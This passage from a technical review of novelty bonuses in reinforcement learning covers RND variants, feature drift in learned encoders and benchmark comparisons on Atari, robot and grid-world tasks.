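Jeong and colleagues replace the random target network with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random directions, frequencies and starting points. Each output of the target is

f(x) = √2·cos(ω·x + b),

where ω is a random list of frequencies and b a random shift. They call the method RFF-RND. In the version they use for agents, the frequencies follow a bell curve whose width is 1/α, and the target's values on two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2α²). The bandwidth α is thus the distance over which the target's values stay closely related.

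| Distance between inputs | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

With a small bandwidth, the predictor can learn almost nothing from the values on visited inputs about the target 2 units away, so the score there stays high. If the bandwidth is large, the predictor can still extrapolate that far, and the score may be low. The cosine target also avoids part of the brightness problem, because its average square is 1 however large the input is, though the predictor's own output can still grow with scale.

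In two-dimensional tests, RFF-RND separated visited from unvisited regions more clearly than standard RND. Small bandwidths gave noisy scores, and large ones blurred the boundaries. The measured scores also matched the theory closely when the target had enough outputs. On one test dataset, the correlation between measured and predicted scores rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to 0.97 with 64, and hardly changed with the width of the predictor. This is good evidence for the formula in two dimensions, but Jeong and colleagues say that high-dimensional images need further study.

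They also trained agents on four Atari games and four tasks with a simulated robot arm, five runs each. All agents used PPO, the learning algorithm from the original RND work, with either no bonus or one of three versions of RND.

| Task | Result with RFF-RND |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Kept improving after the other agents had leveled off |
| Venture and Freeway | Improved earlier in training |
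| Frogger | About as good as the other versions of RND |
| Reaching | Solved the task fastest |
| Pushing | The only agent to reach 80% success |
| Sliding | Learned faster at first, with a similar final result |
| Picking up and placing | Best final result |

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the agents did better because RND missed less novelty. Jeong and colleagues did not compare the bonuses in these tasks with visit counts. They also chose the bandwidth α for each task from a small set of values, and the choice mattered. On the robot tasks, agents with α = 2 or 3 took over 75% longer to reach 50% success than agents with α = 1. Jeong and colleagues suggest starting with α at a half, a third or a fifth of the median distance between inputs.

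A sharper target makes RND more sensitive to noise, and Jeong and colleagues state that their design does not remove the noisy-TV problem. They consider an observation that contains the true state plus random noise with standard deviation σ in q dimensions. For two observations of the same state, the target's values have an average correlation of

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2).

With σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy pixels, the similarity between the target's outputs for two views of the same place is 0.78 for α = 2, 0.37 for α = 1 and only 0.02 for α = 0.5. At the smallest bandwidth, then, the two outputs are almost unrelated. If the predictor also finds the noisy directions hard to learn, the place keeps its bonus however often the agent returns. Jeong and colleagues propose a large bandwidth for the noise and a small one for everything else, which requires the designer to know which parts of the input are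 noise.

The original target is random too, and its smoothness depends partly on the size of its initial weights. This may be why Pecháč and colleagues list the need to initialize the target properly as one of RND's serious drawbacks. Zanger and colleagues control the smoothness another way, by constructing a target from the gradients of the predictor's earlier layers, so that the errors before training follow the same kernel as the training. In the two-frame example, w and c are then always equal. RND's errors become samples of the uncertainty that remains in exact Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network. They checked this version on the same small artificial dataset, and it has the same limits as the rest of their theory.

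### Uneven scores before and after training

Jeong and colleagues focus mainly on places the agent has never visited, while Yang and colleagues begin with errors that appear even in the agent's own data, which they call "bonus inconsistency". Before training, every place is equally new, but the random networks disagree more in some places than in others. After long training, the bonus should be smaller in places the agent has visited more often, but RND's bonuses no longer distinguish well between more and less visited places.

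Distributional RND (DRND) uses several random targets, usually ten. Each time the predictor trains on an input, DRND picks one target at random and trains the predictor to match its output. The predictor cannot match every target, so it learns an average of the outputs it has received. Only the predictor trains, so the extra targets add little computation.

The bonus has two parts. The first is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the mean of all the targets. In the linear case, its expected value before training is (1 + 1/N)σ²‖x‖², where N is the number of targets, σ² is the variance of the weights and ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Going from one target to ten reduces the factor 1 + 1/N from 2 to 1.1, which shrinks the difference between a bright input and a dim one proportionally. But the ratio between them stays the same, with an input twice as long having four times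 the expected value for any number of targets, so a program that rescales bonuses would restore the original difference.

The second part estimates visit counts. If an input has occurred n times, the ideal predictor outputs the average of n random answers. Let μ be the mean of the targets' outputs, B the mean of their squares and f the predictor's output. Then

(f² − μ²)/(B − μ²)

has an expected value of exactly 1/n, and its square root serves as the count bonus 1/√n. The coin-flip method of Lobel and colleagues is a special case with two constant targets, +1 and −1. An agent using DRND adds the two parts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first part falls to about a hundredth of the second during training, so the estimated count dominates later on despite its small weight.

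This estimate can be very noisy. Suppose there are two targets, with outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 on some frame, so that μ = 0.5 and B = 0.34. If three of the first four answers are 0.2 and one is 0.8, the predictor learns 0.35, and the formula gives (0.1225 − 0.25)/0.09, or about −1.4, which has no real square root. The correct value is 0.25. The estimate is correct on average over all possible answers, and using many outputs reduces the noise. But the typical error shrinks only like 1/√n while the quantity itself shrinks like 1/n, so the relative error grows with the number of visits. Coin flips avoid this problem because their mean is zero.

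Yang and colleagues tested the bonuses on 100 random datasets of points in a square. They measured the mismatch between two distributions by KL divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

| Comparison | RND | DRND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with equal bonuses everywhere | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| After training, with 1/√n | 0.095 | 0.048 |

The improvement before training is large. The linear formula does not explain it, because scaling all the bonuses equally would not change this measure. The improvement after training is less certain, since the results varied by about 0.04 in either direction.

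Another test used 100 categories, where category 1 occurred once and category 100 a hundred times. DRND's bonuses followed these counts more closely than RND's. All the categories had the same input length and shared no features, so the test measured how well the bonuses reflected counts without the generalization between similar frames that causes errors in images.

Agents with DRND learned faster and finished with higher scores than agents with RND in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. They also did better on tasks with a simulated robot arm and on most tasks with a simulated hand, but had no clear advantage in turning a pen, which needs less exploration. The comparison with coin flips was less fair. The original coin-flip method samples from a memory of old states, but PPO does not keep one, so Yang and colleagues used only the coin-flip formula.

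Better counting does not correct RND's error in the hole of the ring. When Jeong and colleagues examined DRND's two parts separately, the first gave results much like ordinary RND's. The second helped to separate distinct clusters of points, but it did not reliably pick out holes or the gaps between the arms of a spiral. This makes sense because the count formula assumes that the predictor has trained on the input. If the predictor's output on an unvisited input happens to be close to the mean of the targets, both parts are low.

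### Plain and detailed images

Density models tend to treat simple images as familiar. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, found the same tendency in RND. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and compared its errors on new photographs and blurred versions of them. They blurred each image by decomposing each color channel, a 32 by 32 grid of numbers, into up to 32 simple patterns and removing the 28 weakest. Throughout training, RND's errors were lower on average for the blurred images, even though it trained only on sharp ones.

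RND trained on CIFAR-10 also usually gave photographed house numbers lower errors than new CIFAR-10 photographs. A random house number had a higher error than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 21% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RND did much better with two other collections. One was TinyImageNet, a varied set of photographs, whose images had higher errors than CIFAR-10 images 92% of the time.

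Choi and Chung also reversed the roles, training RND on TinyImageNet and testing it on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images scored higher than the TinyImageNet images only 18% of the time, so the TinyImageNet images usually scored higher whichever dataset RND had trained on. For these two datasets, the score depended more on the kind of image than on whether it was familiar.

The behavior of a linear network may explain why fine detail affects an image's score. During training, the network's error in each direction of pixel space shrinks at a rate proportional to how much the training images vary in that direction. Photographs vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than in fine texture. After enough training, nearly all the remaining error is in the fine texture, so an image's score is roughly proportional to the square of how much texture it contains. A blurred copy with a fifth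 of the texture would score one twenty-fifth as high, and an image with ten times the texture would score 100 times as high. Static should also score high for the same reason.

Contrast may also contribute. House numbers vary less around their average color than CIFAR-10 photographs do, so their input vectors are shorter once that average is subtracted, and they score lower under the square law. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports RND results for house numbers at nine levels of brightness. For the version listed with a "Random" perturbation, the chance that a house number scored higher than a CIFAR-10 photograph rose steadily from 0.6% at a fifth of normal brightness to 49.6% at 1.8 times normal. For the three versions that used blurring, that chance fell slightly as brightness increased, so the training method can outweigh the effect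 of brightness.

Those blurred versions follow a remedy by Choi and Chung, which also adds a second random target. The predictor learns to match the first target on the original photographs and the second on blurred copies, but the score measures only the distance from the first. A plain image then scores high because the predictor has learned to produce a different output for blurred images. With this change, house numbers scored higher than CIFAR-10 photographs 98% of the time. However, the designer has to know in advance that blur is the weakness, and in exploration a blurred view of a familiar room may not deserve a bonus.

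Many methods for detecting unfamiliar images share the bias toward complexity. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) plots several detection scores for CIFAR-10 images against each image's compressed file size, and reports that every score except its own depends strongly on that size. The most direct evidence for RND comes from the blurring experiments, which used still photographs and a fixed training set. No study seems to have measured how RND's error varies with the complexity of the frames an agent meets while exploring. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that a crowded room the agent knows well can keep a larger bonus than a bare corridor it has just entered.

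## Bonuses that change because the features change

RND's target never changes, so its features never improve. Many other novelty bonuses use features that a network learns while the agent explores. Learned features can leave out irrelevant detail, but they keep changing during training, so the bonus for a frame can rise even after the agent has seen it many times.

### Pixels and three kinds of features

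Most of the detail in a game frame doesn't matter to the agent. Suppose a model predicts frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and background flicker causes a squared error of 0.01 on each of the 7,056 pixels, for a total of about 71. If a 30-pixel key disappears unexpectedly and the model is wrong by 1 on each of its pixels, the total rises by only about 30. A bonus computed from pixel errors therefore depends mostly on the background.

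Designers can avoid this by passing each frame through an encoder, a network that reduces the frame to a shorter list of numbers, its features. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) compared raw pixels with three kinds of features. Their agents' only reward was the error in predicting the next frame's features from the current frame and action. Burda and colleagues argue that good features should be compact (few numbers, without irrelevant detail), sufficient (nothing important missing) and stable (the same frame always gets the same features).

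| Features | How the encoder works | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No encoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Its random weights never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Action-inference | It learns features that reveal which action the agent took between two frames | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Variational autoencoder | It learns to compress frames and reconstruct them | Yes | Yes | No |

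No option is certain to meet all three criteria. The bonus changes as the predictor learns, and it also changes when the features change. Burda and colleagues wanted to keep this second source of change as small as possible.

Pixels did badly in every game tested. The autoencoder did no better than the other two encoders and was somewhat unstable, so only random and action-inference features were tested on the full set of 48 Atari games. Agents with action-inference features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. (An appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Action-inference features did better than random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48. Chance would give 24, so neither kind was clearly better.

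Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did so well partly because they are stable. The comparison can't isolate the effect of stability, because the two kinds of features also represent different things. When agents trained on one level of Super Mario Bros. moved to another, both kinds helped on a level that looked similar, but only the learned action-inference features helped on a level with nighttime colors.

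### A familiar frame with a new score

Suppose the encoder describes each frame by a single number. For a frame the agent has visited many times, the feature value is 1.0 and the predictor's output is also 1.0, so the bonus is zero. Further training of the encoder then moves the feature value to 1.5, a change called feature drift. Until the predictor learns the new value, the squared error is (1.5 − 1.0)² = 0.25, and the frame earns a bonus as if it were new.

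A single jump does little harm. If each training step closes a tenth of the gap between the predictor's output and the feature value, the bonus falls to 0.03 after ten steps. But if the feature keeps moving, the gap never closes. It settles at the size where each training step removes as much as the drift adds.

| Drift per step | Share of the gap closed per step | Lasting bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, always in the same direction | 0.1 | 0.25 |
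| 0.025, always in the same direction | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05, always in the same direction | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.05, in a random direction each time | 0.1 | 0.013 on average |

A faster predictor reduces this bonus, but in the two-room game, where the predictor had too little capacity, it increased the lasting bonus. Random drift matters much less than steady drift because most of its movements cancel out. Steady drift has to end eventually unless the features can keep growing.

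Drift misleads the policy only if the features of some familiar frames move more than those of others.

### How a policy can keep the features moving

The frames that the policy collects usually train the encoder too, so the policy can influence the drift. Suppose training on the left room gives a certain frame there a feature value of 1.0, and training on the right room moves it to 1.5. If the agent stays in the left room, the predictor learns the value 1.0 and the bonus disappears. If the agent spends time in the right room and then returns, the frame has a value of 1.5 but the predictor still outputs 1.0, so the agent earns a bonus of 0.25. Training on the left room then moves the value back to 1.0, and the agent can repeat the trip.

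The predictor has forgotten nothing here, so giving it more capacity wouldn't help. The cycle ends only if training produces encoder weights that suit both rooms, which is more likely if the encoder also trains on old frames. This behavior is a theoretical possibility, and no experiment seems to have shown a policy doing it.

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) states that a state the agent has visited must never count as novel again, or the agent can collect reward by cycling through a few states. The paper's agents explore web applications and earn a bonus for actions that run parts of the application's code for the first time. The record of code already run carries over between episodes and can't drift because it involves no learned features, but few environments offer anything like it.

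### Features that hide what is new

Features can also cause missed novelty. If an encoder gives two observations the same features, every estimator that uses only those features, even one that counts perfectly, gives them the same score.

Action-inference features are prone to leaving out changes that the agent can't affect. For example, a corridor might have a signal lamp that turns green when a distant gate opens on a timer. The agent can't affect the lamp, and the lamp's color doesn't help to infer whether the agent stepped left or right, so the encoder isn't trained to represent it. The first frame with a green lamp then gets the same features as thousands of frames with a red one. The agent earns no bonus for noticing the change, though the change might have led it to the gate.

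Designers choose these features because they leave out what the agent can't control. The Atari game Pitfall, for example, shows a running timer that would otherwise make familiar scenes look new. But the encoder can't distinguish a timer like this from something useful, such as a lamp.

An encoder trained to infer the action between two frames can also lose things that the agent does affect. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, point out that a small local movement is often enough to infer an action. If the player shifts a few pixels to the left, the encoder needs to represent that shift but not the room where it happened. They instead infer actions from a longer sequence of frames and actions with some parts hidden, so that the encoder has to keep more context. On DM-HARD-8, a set of eight tasks in 3D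 worlds, these features did better than one-step features with both novelty bonuses they tried.

One-step action inference is still in use. *CIG* (2026) has a baseline that relies on it, E3B, a bonus that compares each observation only with others from the same episode. An encoder changes little during one episode, so drift should have little effect on E3B, but it still can't detect anything its features leave out.

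In the extreme case, the encoder gives every observation the same features. *CURIO* (2026), which rewards a language model for errors in predicting its own internal features, warns that this can happen when an encoder and predictor are trained together on prediction error alone. If the encoder outputs zero for every observation, the predictor can do the same, and the bonus is zero everywhere.

### Moving the target on purpose

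Pecháč and colleagues deliberately train RND's target network, partly to stop the bonus from vanishing. One of their three variants pushes the features of different frames apart. Another learns which frames follow each other, and the third keeps the features of consecutive frames close while forcing features to vary across a batch. Besides Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, they tested eight other games, with up to nine runs each. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the game score rose. The last four games in the table come from Procgen, a collection of computer-generated games, and use levels that an ordinary agent fails to solve.

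| Game | No bonus | RND | Trained targets, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 1.19 | 6.63 | 4.73 to 10.05 |
| Venture | 0 | 11.18 | 9.54 to 11.36 |
| Private Eye | 0.81 | 2.41 | 3.79 to 6.44 |
| Solaris | 8.08 | 3.84 | 3.96 to 11.61 |
| Caveflyer | 0 | 0 | 7.28 to 11.14 |
| Coinrun | 0 | 0.25 | 2.55 to 9.40 |
| Jumper | 0 | 0.03 | 9.22 to 9.76 |
| Climber | 0 | 1.00 | 1.48 to 6.62 |

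The improvement is large on the Procgen levels and uneven elsewhere. In Venture, the best variant was statistically indistinguishable from RND.

They also tested the bonuses directly, on 2,700 frames from a trained agent's play in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained each estimator on only the earlier frames, then scored both the earlier and later ones. RND's error converged toward zero. With trained targets, unseen frames kept scoring much higher than seen ones, with peaks where the agent was about to enter a new room. Drift alone would have raised the scores of seen frames too, so this gap suggests that the trained features help to recognize new frames.

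The size of the bonus is weaker evidence. In this game, the trained targets' outputs were on average 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as those of RND's target. Squared errors grow with the square of the length, so scale alone could make them 6 to 11 times as large.

Training the target also made it less stable. In the variant that learns which frames follow each other, the features eventually began to grow exponentially, until training broke down. Pecháč and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that doesn't limit the features' size, combined with a steady supply of new frames. They had to add a penalty to control the growth.

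In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) report the strongest results in favor of moving targets. Their agent earns a bonus for errors in predicting the features of future frames. These features come from a target encoder, whose weights move 1% of the way toward those of the encoder being trained after each training step. For comparison, they froze the target encoder at its random starting weights. The scores below are percentages of human performance, capped at 100 in each game and averaged across games.

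| Agent | Ten Atari games | DM-HARD-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving target | 93.62 | 69.87 |
| Same method with a frozen target | 6.81 | 19.85 |
| RND | 78.32 | 14.36 |
| No bonus | 63.38 | 7.10 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that learned targets are vital. But on Atari, the agent with the frozen target did far worse than an agent with no bonus, so the lack of a useful bonus can't fully explain its low score. RND also has a frozen target, and it scored 78.32. In Guo and colleagues' method, the policy uses the same encoder as the prediction model, and training that encoder to predict random features may have harmed the policy directly.

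The results on DM-HARD-8 are more convincing, because both methods with frozen targets did poorly there, although both reached the maximum score on one task, Navigate Cubes. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features encourages agents to move around, which is enough for that task, whereas the other tasks require handling objects and using tools.

Guo and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target, which also limits the effect of drift. Suppose the newer encoder's value for a frame jumps from 1.0 to 1.5, and the target closes 1% of the remaining gap at each step. If the predictor closes 10% of its own gap to the target per step, the largest squared error is about 0.0015, compared with 0.25 when the target jumps at once. They scale the features and predictions to a length of 1 before comparing them, so growing features can't inflate the bonus.

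### Keeping learned features still

In these comparisons, the trained target has better features than the random one and also keeps changing. An experiment by Saade and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of these two differences.

RECODE groups similar features into clusters and keeps a visit count for each. Feature drift affects these counts even though they involve no predictor. If a cluster has recorded 10,000 visits to a room, the bonus there is 0.01. When the encoder changes and the room's frames move away from that cluster, the bonus jumps to around 1, and the old cluster stays in memory with a high count that no longer corresponds to anything. RECODE therefore multiplies all counts by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that the counts of outdated clusters shrink and the program eventually replaces those clusters.

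Without this discount, agents did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall when the encoder trained during exploration. Saade and colleagues then froze an encoder from an agent that had played 400 million frames and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This agent did about as well without the discount as with it. The agents' behavior changed during training in both experiments, which suggests that the changing features caused the difference. But these results are game scores, so they can't be used to identify which frames looked new because of drift.

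The new agent also scored much higher than the original had when Saade and colleagues copied its encoder. Good features therefore don't seem to need to keep changing, at least with this estimator. This weakens the case for seeking moving targets for their own sake, though an agent still had to explore for 400 million frames to train the encoder.

Discounting corrects for drift, but it also keeps the bonuses for some familiar places permanently too high, as a density model with a constant step size does. With the factor of 0.999 that Saade and colleagues used on Atari, a cluster that receives 1% of all visits settles at a count of about 10, however long the agent plays.

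Freezing the encoder from the start avoids both problems, but it requires suitable training data. Burda and colleagues objected that an agent acting at random would supply frames only from near its starting point. *Just Cluster It* (Wagner and Harmeling, 2024) instead uses DINO, an image encoder already trained on a large collection of images. After each episode, the method groups the frames by their DINO features and compares each group with a table of earlier ones. It adds the group's visits to the most similar entry, or creates a new entry if none is similar enough. The agent then receives the usual count bonus.

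In Habitat, a simulator with realistic indoor scenes, agents exploring without a task reward visited about 17,000 states with DINO features, 14,000 with random features and 5,000 with RND. Both the DINO and random features were frozen, so DINO's advantage over random features must come from what its features represent, not from their stability. The comparison with RND is less controlled because the RND agents used a different learning algorithm. In VizDoom, a simpler 3D game, random features did slightly better than DINO features.

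Frozen features can't drift, but they can still merge different observations. If DINO's training didn't produce features that distinguish an open lock from a closed one, further exploration can't change that. A stricter similarity threshold can't separate frames that have the same features either. In Habitat, a very strict threshold also reduced the number of states visited, because it spread the visits over too many entries.

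### Measured drift and suspected drift

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trains a language model with an extra learned reward rather than a novelty bonus. The reward is computed from features of the prompt and response. Over 1,000 training steps, its variance was 0.002 with features from a frozen encoder and 0.087 with features from the model in training. The trained model's win rate on a standard benchmark was also lower with the changing features, at 87.1% compared with 90.8%. This is good evidence that feature drift can shift a learned reward and do some harm. But this reward doesn't depend on visits, so the result isn't evidence that drift makes familiar things look new.

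The same work cites an earlier finding that features can drift like a random walk during training. If the features behind novelty bonuses drift this way, the lasting bonus in the example above would be closer to 0.013 than to 0.25.

Recent work on novelty bonuses themselves mostly cites feature drift as an explanation. *CURIO* mentions it when describing its prediction error but doesn't measure it. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), on agents that work from images and language, describes nearly the opposite problem. The predictor learns so much faster than the visual encoder that the bonus vanishes early, which the paper calls "curiosity drain". To fix this, it resets part of the predictor to random weights whenever the error stops changing, while keeping the trained encoder. This restores the bonus, but presumably for familiar observations as well as new ones.

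No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much of a novelty bonus comes from drift, though the measurement would be simple. A researcher could save copies of the encoder during training, then score a stored set of familiar frames with the old and new encoders against the same predictor. Any difference between the scores would be due to drift. In the example above, the old encoder gives an error of 0 and the new one gives 0.25, so the whole bonus comes from drift. The researcher should compare the bonuses before rescaling, because the batch-by-batch rescaling that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes can change a score even when the features are fixed. To find out whether the policy exploits the drift, the researcher would also need to check whether the agent returns most often to the familiar places where drift has raised the bonus most.

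## Tests of whether agents maximize the bonus at all

A wrongly high bonus, whether from feature drift or another error, misleads an agent only if the policy pursues it. Mahankali and colleagues measured how well a policy pursues the bonus in a world small enough to compute the best policy exactly. For most of training, acting at random would have earned more of the RND bonus than the trained agent did. An agent that explores well can produce the same numbers, so they don't show that the agent failed to explore.

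### A grid world with a known best policy

The grid has about 2,500 positions. The agent starts each episode in the top right corner and takes 1,000 steps, observing only its coordinates. It learns by PPO, and its only reward is the RND bonus. At several points in training, Mahankali and colleagues froze the bonus and found the best policy for it by value iteration, which updates each position's value from its neighbors' values until they stop changing.

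A count-based bonus can only fall, but the RND bonus sometimes rose. In the top left corner it was 0 at episode 10 and about 0.2 at episode 20, the highest in the grid. Near the middle of the bottom edge it rose from about 0.05 at episode 20 to about 0.1 at episode 30. If the agent had already visited these places, the later scores were false novelty. If it had not, the corner's earlier score of 0 was missed novelty, and the rise partly corrected it. Mahankali and colleagues describe the places as visited, but they show visit counts only for training as a whole. Scores also rose with a much larger predictor, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause.

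They looked for the same effect in thirteen Atari games, chosen because RND had clearly beaten plain PPO in them in earlier work. They trained agents on the bonus alone and tracked how much bonus a random policy would earn. A random policy always visits the same mix of frames, so its total should fall steadily as the predictor learns, but in most of the games it didn't. Some of this may come from normalization, because RND keeps adjusting the scale of its frames and bonuses as the agent reaches new places.

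In the grid world, they compared the trained agent with a random policy under the same frozen bonus, averaging over 100 episodes.

| Episode | Trained agent | Random policy | Random total divided by trained total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 218.77 | 41.01 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 14.71 | 27.34 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 21.50 | 35 |
| 25 | 1.36 | 12.03 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 10.64 | 56 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 5.95 | 24 |

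The trained policy might have been too predictable, so Mahankali and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions random, over four settings. The random policy earned more than the trained one in 19 of the 24 comparisons, but the totals were erratic. At one setting, the trained agent earned 53.22 at episode 30, more than the random policy, and 0.32 at episode 35.

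At the same setting, the random policy's total rose from 11.05 at episode 20 to 36.37 at episode 30. After 1,000 random steps, an agent is typically about 22 positions from its starting corner in each direction, less than halfway across the grid. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the area around the start, which the agent passes through in every episode. This rise is better evidence of false novelty than the rise in the far corner.

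### A policy lagging behind a moving score

A working estimator should give a low bonus where the agent has just been. Suppose a world has ten rooms and an exact count-based bonus, and in each episode the agent visits one new room 100 times. If a researcher freezes the bonus after the first episode, the agent's current policy still leads to the first room and earns 0.1 per visit. A policy that picks rooms at random earns (0.1 + 9 × 1)/10 = 0.91. The random policy keeps earning more until the agent has visited all ten rooms, even though the agent explores very efficiently.

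The grid-world table fits this pattern. At episode 10 the trained agent earned over five times as much as the random policy, so it had learned to collect the bonus. By episode 15 the predictor had presumably learned the places the agent preferred. Mahankali and colleagues point out that the bonus changes every episode and that a few training steps can't fully adapt a neural network to it. They also acknowledge that RND explores far better than PPO alone.

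The trained agent collected far less bonus than the exact best policy would have. At episode 20, the top left corner scored about 0.2 and was 50 steps from the start. An agent that walked straight there and stayed for the remaining 950 steps would have earned about 950 × 0.2 = 190, some 300 times the trained agent's total. The trained agent's total was therefore low even though bonus was still available. Its path rarely matched the best one at other times either.

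The best policy for a frozen bonus explores poorly, since it spends 950 steps in one corner. If the agent did this during training, the predictor would learn the corner and the score would fall. The gap between 190 and 0.62 measures how poorly the agent's policy exploits the current score, including its errors, but is little help in predicting how many places the agent will eventually visit.

The gap could come from lag or from a policy that would do badly even with a fixed bonus. A researcher could distinguish these by freezing the bonus at episode 20 and continuing to train the policy. If the policy's total climbed toward 190, lag would be the main cause.

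### Rewards that measure no novelty

If policies follow the novelty score so loosely, its accuracy may not matter much. To test this, Mahankali and colleagues replaced it with random potential functions (RPF), which contain no information about past visits. A random network Φ assigns a number to each frame, and the reward for moving from frame s to frame s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 2 at a ladder and 5 at a door. With γ = 1, the agent gets a reward of 3 for walking from the ladder to the door and −3 for walking back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Adding rewards of this form does not change the best policy for an endless task. The program gives Φ a new random final layer every five rounds of training, which pulls the agent toward different places over time.

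They trained agents on the thirteen Atari games with task rewards included, five runs per game. To combine the games, they scaled each game's scores so that PPO without a bonus got 0 and RND got 1. The overall figures below average the middle half of the runs.

| Added reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| RPF | 0.73 |
| RPF without resets | 0.37 |
| RND's error put through the same formula | 0.65 |
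| Random reward for each frame, with resets | 0.40 |
| Random reward for each frame, never reset | 0.45 |
| Noise unrelated to the frame | −0.15 |

RPF beat RND in seven of the thirteen games and plain PPO in ten. Mahankali and colleagues estimate a 0.41 probability that an RPF run beats an RND run on the same game, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.46. The whole interval is below 0.5, which suggests that RND has a modest advantage, but they conclude that it has no significant one. They also tuned RPF on Venture, one of the thirteen games, while taking RND's settings from earlier work.

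Some of these games seem to be poor tests of exploration. In Kangaroo and Tennis, even noise unrelated to the frame did better than RND. In Frostbite, a random reward that never changed averaged 4,455 points, compared with 1,740 for RND. RND's gains over plain PPO in such games therefore aren't evidence that seeking novelty helped.

The results were different in Montezuma's Revenge, where RND averaged 2,496 points and RPF 546, while PPO alone, the random rewards for single frames and the noise all scored close to zero. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that RPF's constantly changing reward keeps the agent from remembering which regions are promising, whereas RND's bonus changes smoothly and fades.

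### Telling the policy which reward is in force

An RPF agent receives no signal when its random reward changes. The published follow-up, *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024), adds one. Its method, RLE, draws a random list of numbers z at the start of each episode, and sometimes again during a long one, and gives z to the policy as an extra input. The added reward for a frame s is φ(s)·z, where φ(s) is a list of features of the frame.

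Suppose a hall has features (0.6, 0.8) and a kitchen has features (0.8, −0.6). If z is (1, 0), the agent earns 0.6 in the hall and 0.8 in the kitchen, so it should go to the kitchen. If z is (0, 1), it earns 0.8 in the hall and −0.6 in the kitchen, so it should go to the hall. One policy can learn to do both because its input includes the current z.

In a grid of four rooms joined by narrow openings, RLE agents with no task reward spread their visits more widely than RND agents. With a reward of 1 in the far corner, RLE averaged 0.6 over five runs and RND averaged 0. To test for the noisy-TV problem, the researchers made the observations random inside a small patch of the grid. The RLE agent found the patch but kept exploring elsewhere. RLE does not reward prediction error, so the agent gets no lasting bonus from the patch's unpredictability.

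Across 57 Atari games, RLE had a higher combined score than RND, plain PPO, and an agent that adds noise to its network's weights. RND was not reliably better than plain PPO. On nine simulated robot tasks, RLE was more likely than not to beat RND on a given task, though their combined scores were similar. When the researchers withheld z from the policy, RLE performed worse in Venture.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RLE averaged 79 points, compared with 4,407 for RND and 2,077 for PPO with no bonus. Mahankali and colleagues acknowledge that the game remains difficult without a novelty bonus. PPO had scored 0.1 in the earlier preprint, which used different code and shorter training, so comparisons between studies of this game are unreliable.

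In most Atari games, then, errors in a novelty score probably do little harm to the agent's performance, because even accurate scores would barely improve it. Montezuma's Revenge is an exception, and much of the evidence on how agents respond to novelty bonuses comes from that game.

### Whether gains carry over to other games

An earlier comparison found the same divide between Montezuma's Revenge and other games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* tested pseudo-counts, RND and prediction error in action-inference features with one learning algorithm, Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action. All agents trained for 200 million frames, with five runs each on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers tuned the bonuses on that game and used the same settings in every game. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes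 the action it values most but sometimes acts at random.

On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. But on five of six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar, ε-greedy was well ahead. The ranking of the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge didn't predict their ranking on other games.

The researchers also tested five games, all of them easy to explore except Freeway. Pseudo-counts made the agent worse in every game except Seaquest. RND and the action-inference bonus matched ε-greedy but didn't beat it. These results don't show whether the agent pursued false novelty or real novelty unrelated to the task, since either would lower the score.

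Researchers originally classified games as hard because an older algorithm with ε-greedy exploration failed at them. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration was often competitive with novelty bonuses, so some of the progress credited to the bonuses may have come from better learning algorithms. RND may also perform better than the benchmark results suggest, because it was tested without the techniques usually used with it.

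### Errors the agent has never met

RND computes a bonus for a frame only after the agent has reached it, so even a policy that adapted perfectly to every bonus it received would leave many of the estimator's errors unexploited.

Suppose an agent earns a steady bonus of 0.1 per step in a corridor. A door it has never opened leads to a frame that the estimator would wrongly score at 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the corridor is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The agent has no data about the door, so if its value estimates start at zero, it values opening the door at 0 and stays in the corridor, regardless of how the estimator would score the frame. It can learn to return for the bonus only after it opens the door by chance.

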